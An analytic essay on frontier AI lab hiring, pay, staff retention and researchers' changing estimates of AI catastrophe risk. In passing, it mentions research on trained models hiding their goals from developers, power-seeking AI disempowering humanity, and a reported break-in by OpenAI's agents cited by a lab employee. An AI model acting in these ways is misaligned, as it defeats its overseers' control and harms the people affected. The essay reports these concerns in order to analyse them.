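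Pang accepted, and at least three of his team followed him. Meta's hires from OpenAI included Beyer, the two colleagues who had set up OpenAI's Zurich office with him, and Trapit Bansal, who had worked on OpenAI's first reasoning model. Burleigh (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million*, counted at least seven recruits from OpenAI by August. Sohail, in *Anthropic Co-Founder Says Meta Attempted The Same Multi-Million-Dollar Tactic*, described a list of 44 people in the new unit, of whom 40%, or about 18, came from OpenAI.

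Dario Amodei said that far fewer people had left Anthropic for Meta, "and it's not for lack of trying". He said many of his staff had turned Meta down, some refusing even to talk to Zuckerberg, and he put this down to their belief in the mission. But he was speaking on a podcast as the head of a company that was trying to hire, and neither he nor Meta has published how many people at each lab received an offer, so nobody can calculate a refusal rate.

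A rough check supports him. Keenable's *Meta was the central clearinghouse in the frontier-lab talent market*, an automated tally of press reports from January 2025 to August 2026, found 29 researchers who moved to Meta from other frontier labs. Thirteen came from OpenAI and 13 from DeepMind, so at most three came from Anthropic. If Anthropic's staff had left for Meta at the same rate per head as OpenAI's, about seven would have gone. The numbers are small and the press misses many moves, so this is only mild evidence that Anthropic's staff were harder to lure away with money.

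OpenAI's leaders used the language of mission too. Altman said that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted an offer, and told his researchers in a memo that "missionaries will beat mercenaries", as Parekh recalls in *AI*. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, also told staff that the company was revising its pay and that its leaders were talking around the clock with people who had offers. Anthropic kept to its fixed pay and refused to match any offer, so those who stayed there did so without a raise, whereas people who stayed at OpenAI may have done so for one.

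They did have another financial reason to stay. Investors had valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, and by 1 August it was close to raising money at $170 billion, according to Shibu (2025), in *‘We Don’t Negotiate’*. Consider an engineer who would forfeit $10 million of Anthropic shares, at the March price, by leaving for a $100 million package at Meta. Ignoring the issue of new shares, she comes out ahead by staying if

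future valuation > $61.5 billion × (100 ÷ 10) = $615 billion

In the summer of 2025 that would have taken a lot of optimism. A year later Fore reported that Anthropic was aiming for a stock-market value of $2 trillion, at which her shares would be worth about $325 million. The outcome was the same for people who refused Meta out of conviction and people who refused it as an investment.

The two motives are also hard to separate within one person. Someone who expects AI to become vastly more powerful within a few years has reason both to fear it and to think that shares in a leading lab are undervalued. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, researchers who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to worry about extinction or alignment. Expecting rapid progress could therefore lead someone to refuse out of fear, greed or both.

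The same expectation can lead people to take the money. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), some researchers fear that AI will soon automate part of their work and weaken their bargaining power, which is a reason to take high pay while they can. Public companies' shares suit that purpose, and Fortune (2026) reports that Google and Meta have offered stock that researchers can sometimes sell within months.

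Several of Meta's recruits soon left, some of them for OpenAI. Amodei had predicted something similar, arguing that Meta was trying to buy alignment with its mission, which money can't buy, and that its offers would select the wrong people. The early exits fit his theory, but they could also reflect a market in which everyone with rare skills moves often. Researchers told Axios that they care about computing power, influence over what a lab builds and the freedom to pursue their own technical approach. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines, a start-up she had co-founded, saying that the role had harmed her health. Days later, The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on AI that helps build its successors.

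### Whether high pay rules out conviction

Anthropic advertises base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for experienced software engineers, not counting shares. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries*, the engineer Gergely Orosz said Amodei's worry about recruits who come for the money sounded odd, given that Anthropic reportedly pays more than any other lab.

Anthropic's pay has been used to argue that most of its employees do not care very much about safety. People will usually accept less pay for work they believe in, as the online workers in Burbano's experiments and OpenAI's first researchers in 2015 did. If Anthropic's employees cared a lot about safety, the argument goes, it could hire them for less than OpenAI pays, but it does not pay less.

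Defenders reply that Anthropic hires from a smaller pool. Few engineers are both good enough to build frontier models and seriously worried about them, so a company that requires both must outbid others for the same few people. That competition could cancel out any pay cut they would accept for the company's mission.

The reply works only for some kinds of hiring. Suppose there are 1,000 qualified engineers, of whom 200 are worried about AI. Each worried engineer would take $100,000 a year less than her best outside offer to work at a safety-minded lab, and the other 800 would take no pay cut. The best outside offer is $700,000 for 50 of the worried engineers and $500,000 for everyone else. The lab pays everyone the same salary.

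| Whom the lab hires | Salary it must pay | Worried share of hires |
|---|---|---|
| 150 people, as cheaply as possible | $400,000 | 100% |
| 500 people, worried or not | $500,000 | At most 30% |
| 190 people, all of them worried | $600,000 | 100% |

Everyone in the highest-paid workforce in the table would have accepted a pay cut to work there, though only 40 of them actually take one. The lab can't fill its 190 places without those 40, whom rivals want most, and because it has a single pay scale, it pays everyone else the same salary. High pay at Anthropic is therefore not enough to determine how much its staff care.

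One objection to the defenders' reply is that the scarcity premium and the mission discount would have to cancel almost exactly for the labs to end up paying about the same, which would be a strange coincidence. The explanation in the middle row doesn't require one. A lab that hires many people has to pay enough to attract the last person it needs, who is probably not worried about AI risk and wants the market rate. Everyone gets that rate, including the many who would have taken less. Since Anthropic has grown to thousands of people, this seems the most likely explanation of its pay. If so, its salaries reflect what the least committed recruits demand and give no information about the rest.

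Wanting money does not show that a person is unworried about AI risk. Amodei and his six co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and an engineer who plans to fund safety research with her shares has good reason to want more of them. A lab may also pay committed people more because they work harder.

When labs offer the same pay, a person's choice between them is more informative about their other reasons for joining. If OpenAI and Anthropic offer an engineer the same amount, she must choose on some basis other than pay, and her beliefs about safety may be one. The Next Web concludes that once every lab pays millions, mission is the only way left to attract staff, but that goes too far, since labs also differ in colleagues, computing power and the prospects for their share price.

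### How growth weakens attrition

If worried people stay longer, the effect on a lab's workforce depends on how fast its hiring is growing. The last factor in the odds formula at the start, the ratio of average tenures, is right for a lab that hires the same number of people every year, but a growing lab needs a different factor.

Let hiring grow at a continuous rate g, and let people in some group leave at a continuous rate d. Of the people hired a years ago, the share still there is e^(−da), and their intake was smaller than today's by a factor of e^(−ga). Adding up every past intake gives

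staff in the group = current yearly hires × ∫₀^∞ e^(−(g+d)a) da = current yearly hires ÷ (g + d)

The tenure factor is therefore

(g + d for unworried staff) ÷ (g + d for worried staff)

When g is large, it swamps the difference between the two leaving rates and the factor falls toward one.

This invented example assumes that worried staff have Anthropic's two-year retention rate of 80% and unworried staff have OpenAI's rate of 67%. Their annual leaving rates are then −ln(0.80) ÷ 2 = 0.112 and −ln(0.67) ÷ 2 = 0.200. The table keeps the earlier example's assumption that 43% of new hires were worried, and uses four growth rates: Zeki's figures for DeepMind and Anthropic, and two round numbers.

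| Yearly growth in hiring | g | Tenure factor | Worried share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.79 | 57% |
| 27% (DeepMind) | 0.24 | 1.25 | 48% |
| 100% | 0.69 | 1.11 | 45% |
| 152% (Anthropic) | 0.92 | 1.09 | 45% |

With steady hiring, the difference in retention raises the share of worried staff by 14 percentage points. If hiring doubles every year, it raises the share by only about two points. So at a lab growing as fast as Anthropic or OpenAI, even a well-measured difference in retention between worried and unworried staff would explain very little of the mix, which depends almost entirely on whom the lab is hiring now.

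Anthropic's recruiter told SignalFire in 2025 that employees could begin interviewing candidates after 30 days and a training course. Newcomers also do a wider range of jobs. SignalFire found that people in recruiting and human resources, finance and legal made up about a sixth of the staff across six frontier labs, a higher share than at the big technology companies.

Attrition would matter more if hiring stopped growing, but the effect would build slowly. In the same example, if a lab doubled its hiring every year and then held it level, the tenure factor would rise only from 1.11 to 1.27 over the next five years.

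Growth does not dilute the effect of leaving rates among people who joined in the same year. Four years after joining, 64% of the worried people would still be there, compared with 45% of the unworried. An intake that was 43% worried at the start would then be 52% worried, even if nobody changed their mind. Long-serving staff could therefore be noticeably more worried than the company as a whole, which is another possible explanation for Samuel Marks's remark that concern rises with seniority.

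## Lab staff who recorded their views before and after joining

Samuel Marks remarked that senior staff worry more, but that doesn't show whether people become more worried the longer they work at a lab. Some people wrote down their views on AI risk both before and after taking the job, so those views can be compared.

If someone's views changed after they joined a lab, the job may not be the reason, since public events could have changed the views of a similar person outside the labs by about as much. The job can also change views through inside information, which can reach outsiders later when the lab publishes it or releases the model. It can also do so through pressure from colleagues, pay or the role, which outsiders don't later experience and which, unlike inside information, is a reason to distrust the resulting opinion.

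### Joe Carlsmith's estimates

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in November 2025, has the fullest record. He had worked full-time since 2019 at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds AI safety work, on a team that studied how soon advanced AI might arrive and how badly it might go. His *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (April 2021) splits the case for catastrophe into six claims and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier claims are true.

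| Claim about the period to 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands power | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% |
| Building a version that never seeks power in unintended ways is much harder than building one that merely looks acceptable | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% |
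| This permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these probabilities come to about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. Raising each of the first five probabilities by 15% of its value, so that 65% becomes 75% and 40% becomes 46%, doubles the product. A doubled p(doom) can therefore result from modest changes in the underlying opinions.

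Carlsmith's estimate passed 10%, the threshold for "worried" in the earlier worked example, while he was still at Open Philanthropy. Any survey using that threshold would count him as a convert, but he changed his mind more than three years before a lab employed him.

Carlsmith wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025) that the technology companies like Anthropic are building had a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. His 2022 estimate covered only AI systems seizing power by 2070, while the new one had no end date and was not limited to that route. A broader risk can't be smaller than a narrower one it contains, so the new figure would be "double-digit" whether his 2022 estimate had risen or stayed the same.

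He did report becoming more pessimistic in one respect before he started at Anthropic, after thinking in detail about how to keep superintelligence under control. He had spent much of the previous year working out the most promising plan he could find, and it came down to getting lucky or getting AI systems to solve the problem.

### What he thought of Anthropic

Carlsmith judged that, overall, Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he was less sure of this than he would have liked. He felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without the company. He also thought Anthropic had a serious chance of causing or playing an important role in human extinction, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He thought the only viable excuse for trying to build superintelligence was that somebody else would build it anyway. He believed Anthropic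 might one day have to drop out of the race, and wished he were more confident that it would do so if necessary.

He joined to help write the principles that describe how Claude should behave, a job he thought suited his background, and to see at first hand a process he had written about from a distance. He acknowledged the objection that most of the danger may come from AI that disobeys its instructions, so better instructions would help little. He also accepted that he was adding to another problem, that Anthropic already employed too many of the people who work on AI safety.

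He believed he was substantially more worried about AI escaping human control than the typical leader or staff member at Anthropic. His case is a useful test because pressure to agree with his colleagues should lower his estimate of the risk over time, whereas alarming inside information should raise it.

He wrote that the company might be something of an echo chamber and that people are "quite epistemically permeable". To protect his judgement, he had already published his main views, planned to keep talking to people who saw things differently, and meant to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave or to see his shares lose value. He would not promise that his views would never move closer to his colleagues', since he had no strong reason to distrust his future conclusions. That seems right, because keeping such a promise would mean ignoring any good evidence for their views.

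One reader of Carlsmith's post asked why he would accept equity when his work might lead him to conclude that releasing a model was unsafe. An Anthropic employee replied that equity had little effect on their own judgement and that people's social and professional surroundings distort judgement far more. Another reader objected that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee also listed other pressures, including a secure high-status job, fear of hurting people's feelings, and the pleasure of being in the know.

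If the employee is right that surroundings shape people's views, comparing statements from before and after they joined a lab will miss some of that influence. Many people who join already have friends at the lab, so their earlier statements may already reflect views common there.

### Carlsmith after joining

Four months into the job, Carlsmith argued in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026) that the world should be "building the brakes", meaning it should gain the ability to slow AI development if safety requires it. He also roughly calculated when delay is worthwhile. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he put the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, at 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both, another year's delay is worthwhile so long as it cuts the risk from AI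 by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points.

Carlsmith thought the first few years of a slowdown would easily meet that threshold, though decades might not. His threshold is at least eight times as high as the one in the earlier Andreessen example because, to be generous to the other side, he allows that superintelligence might end ordinary death.

Carlsmith's March essay warned that restraint could concentrate power or help authoritarian states catch up, and it rejected the idea that people worried about AI should work only on slowing it down. These concessions are weak evidence of his employer's influence, because in November he had already rejected that idea and named authoritarianism and concentrated power as dangers. On military dominance, he had not moved towards the position of his chief executive, Dario Amodei, who proposed in 2024 that a coalition of democracies should seek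 military superiority through AI. One of Carlsmith's central worries in March was a plan that relies on a single country or coalition, "even a democratic one", achieving military dominance with AI.

The calculation estimates the cost of delay rather than his own p(doom), so it can't show whether his p(doom) had changed. In July he signed the statement on pacing the frontier and linked to the March essay as his comment.

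Before joining, Carlsmith had also worried that the job would stop him from speaking freely. He agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval to publish anything about his work there but could otherwise write what he liked, provided he made clear that he spoke only for himself. By April 2026 his blog had two new essays and two talks from his months at the company, though readers can't tell from it what he decided to leave out.

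### Hubinger, Karnofsky and Shah

Evan Hubinger was also concerned about AI risk before he joined Anthropic. In 2019, two years before the company was founded, he co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper on how a trained model might form its own goals and hide them from its developers. The paper gave no p(doom), so it is unclear whether his 2026 estimate of above 10% is higher or lower than his estimate before he joined.

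According to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* (2026), Hubinger later clarified that he considers today's models low risk and fears future AI that improves itself repeatedly. His admission that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence caused a stir, but the company had said in March 2023 that nobody knew how to make powerful systems reliably safe, so a careful applicant could have learned this from outside.

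Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, took leave from it in March 2023 to work directly on AI safety. When 80,000 Hours introduced him on its podcast that year, it mentioned his articles on how the world could stumble into an AI catastrophe and disclosed that he is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. He later joined Anthropic. In July 2025 he gave roughly even odds that things would go well if humanity stayed as reckless as it was.

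Karnofsky was clearly very worried both before and after he joined, and these statements show no sign of a large shift. A start date can also be a poor dividing line. Because of his marriage, he and Anthropic's leaders would have known each other's views long before he worked for them.

Rohin Shah started out more hopeful. In 2019, as a doctoral student at Berkeley, he put the chance that AI would be safe without extra intervention at about 90%, according to Bergal's *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*. He expected AI to develop fairly gradually and researchers to fix safety problems as they appeared. He also saw a roughly 50% chance that a broad training process, similar to how babies learn, would produce AGI within two decades. He then joined DeepMind, and in July 2026 he signed the statement on pacing.

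His signature doesn't necessarily show a reversal, because the text is mild enough that he could have signed it in 2019. But his optimism rested partly on gradual progress, and the statement warns that automated AI research could make progress very fast. If he now shares that fear, one of his reasons for hope has weakened. Outsiders could see much of the evidence for that fear.

### Enthusiasts who signed

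Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee with a large online following, was known for wanting AI development to go ahead. Mowshowitz described him that way in *Read the Roon* in March 2024, and also called him one of the few worthy opponents in debates about AI risk. Roon already worked at OpenAI by then, so the record covers his views only after he joined. He also signed the 2026 statement, but the list that akrolsmir copied includes no comment from him, so his reasons are unclear.

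Dean Ball, now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did explain his signature. He had helped draft the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, which aimed to win an international AI race, partly by removing regulation. In a comment reproduced in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, he wrote that he and most of the signers he knew wanted only a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate", a position compatible with enthusiasm for AI.

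Ball was describing his own acquaintances, who may not be typical of a thousand signers. But given his explanation, a famous optimist's signature is weak evidence that they changed their mind. Joshua Achiam's comment was also guarded. He thought that capabilities with both civilian and military uses "may justify pacing at this point", and hoped that any new government powers would not be excessive.

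Others suspected that signers had hidden motives, such as advertising how powerful their products are. O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, answered that he signed because he agreed with the text, and that every signer he knew was sincere. He is a Google engineer vouching for colleagues, so his account is not conclusive. Still, a marketing motive does not easily explain why some signers criticised their own employers. Swante Scholz of Google, for example, wrote that he feared his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely.

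A missing signature is also a poor guide to what someone believes. In *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a researcher who had been on holiday while the petition circulated said in August that they were "categorically in favor" of it. They said they feared that rapid change would strain a fragile society.

### What signers say surprised them

Several signers described changing their minds after being surprised by the speed of progress. Max Kaufmann of Anthropic wrote that things were moving much faster than he had expected even a year before, and that he was "quite scared". Stephanie Chan of Google, who has worked in AI for a decade, said that progress had surprised her every few months in recent years, even as she kept revising her predictions. Neither said that AI of a given capability now seemed more dangerous than before. Expecting advanced AI sooner can raise p(doom) by itself, since it leaves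 less time to prepare.

These staff cite both public events and their own work as evidence. Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, pointed to the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, which anyone could read about. Alex Cloud of Anthropic pointed to his own work. He wrote his own code a year earlier and now writes none, because Claude runs his experiments. Programmers outside the labs use Claude too, so many of them could have noticed the same shift.

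Nicholas Joseph's account is closer to private information. He wrote that models do more of the work of training Anthropic's next models each month, and that this has significantly increased the team's rate of progress. Outsiders can't check this against the team's records. Jeremy Hadfield, also at Anthropic, said he had seen the pace put pressure on labs to cut corners on safety, which people inside a company are much better placed to notice.

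Working at a lab can also be reassuring. In early 2023 Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who worked at Anthropic, published *Concrete reasons for hope about AI*. In the discussion he said he had seen models trained on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, apply helpfulness and harmlessness to new subjects at least as well as they applied their abilities. He therefore doubted that a model's abilities would suddenly outrun its good behaviour, though he thought such failures were serious and likely enough to watch for.

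A reader disagreed, citing published Anthropic research that Hubinger had worked on, and thought the method's drawbacks were unacceptable. So an employee's everyday observations and his company's published results supported opposite conclusions, and working there had not settled the question. Hatfield-Dodds also signed the 2026 statement, which is consistent with his earlier hopes.

An anonymous signer at Anthropic wrote that many politicians still suspected AI's abilities were marketing, while people inside the companies were debating whether AI would advance itself beyond human control in two years or in four. The debate may reflect inside knowledge, but it would sound much the same if colleagues had talked one another into these expectations.

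### Size and direction of the change

Very few of these people gave a number more than once. Carlsmith's estimate roughly doubled between 2021 and 2022, while he worked outside the labs. Amodei put the chance of things going wrong at 10% or 20% in 2023, and told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of them going "really, really badly". He was at Anthropic both times, so the job could have contributed to the rise. But public evidence also made Paul Christiano more worried while he worked outside the labs, and a modest rise inside a lab is about what one would expect if insiders and outsiders were reacting to the same events.

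Most of the changes these people describe are towards more worry or towards expecting powerful AI sooner. Nobody in this group reported a large fall in p(doom) after joining, though Hatfield-Dodds's hopeful post comes closest. Nobody's concern first appeared in the months after starting at a lab, and Carlsmith, Hubinger and Karnofsky had already published theirs before joining.

However, the sample is poorly suited to detecting influence. People who publish a probability of catastrophe have usually thought hard about the subject and have a reputation for consistency to protect. The American voting study suggests that people who arrive without a settled view are the most open to influence. Few of them leave a written record from before they joined.

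Those who do write may also withhold some of their views. Carlsmith showed his November post to the communications staff of both his old and new employers before publishing it. He noted that Anthropic once had secret non-disparagement agreements, which it has since dropped and no longer enforces. An employee who has grown more critical has more reason to stay silent than one who has come to admire the company, so published accounts would make a lab's effect on its staff look more favourable than it is.

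People whose views change a lot after joining may no longer be employees when they record their new views. Jacob Coxon signed in July as a member of Anthropic's staff and resigned in September, so a collection of current employees' views would have included him in August but not in October. Someone reassured by the job would probably stay, but would have less reason to announce the change in their views.
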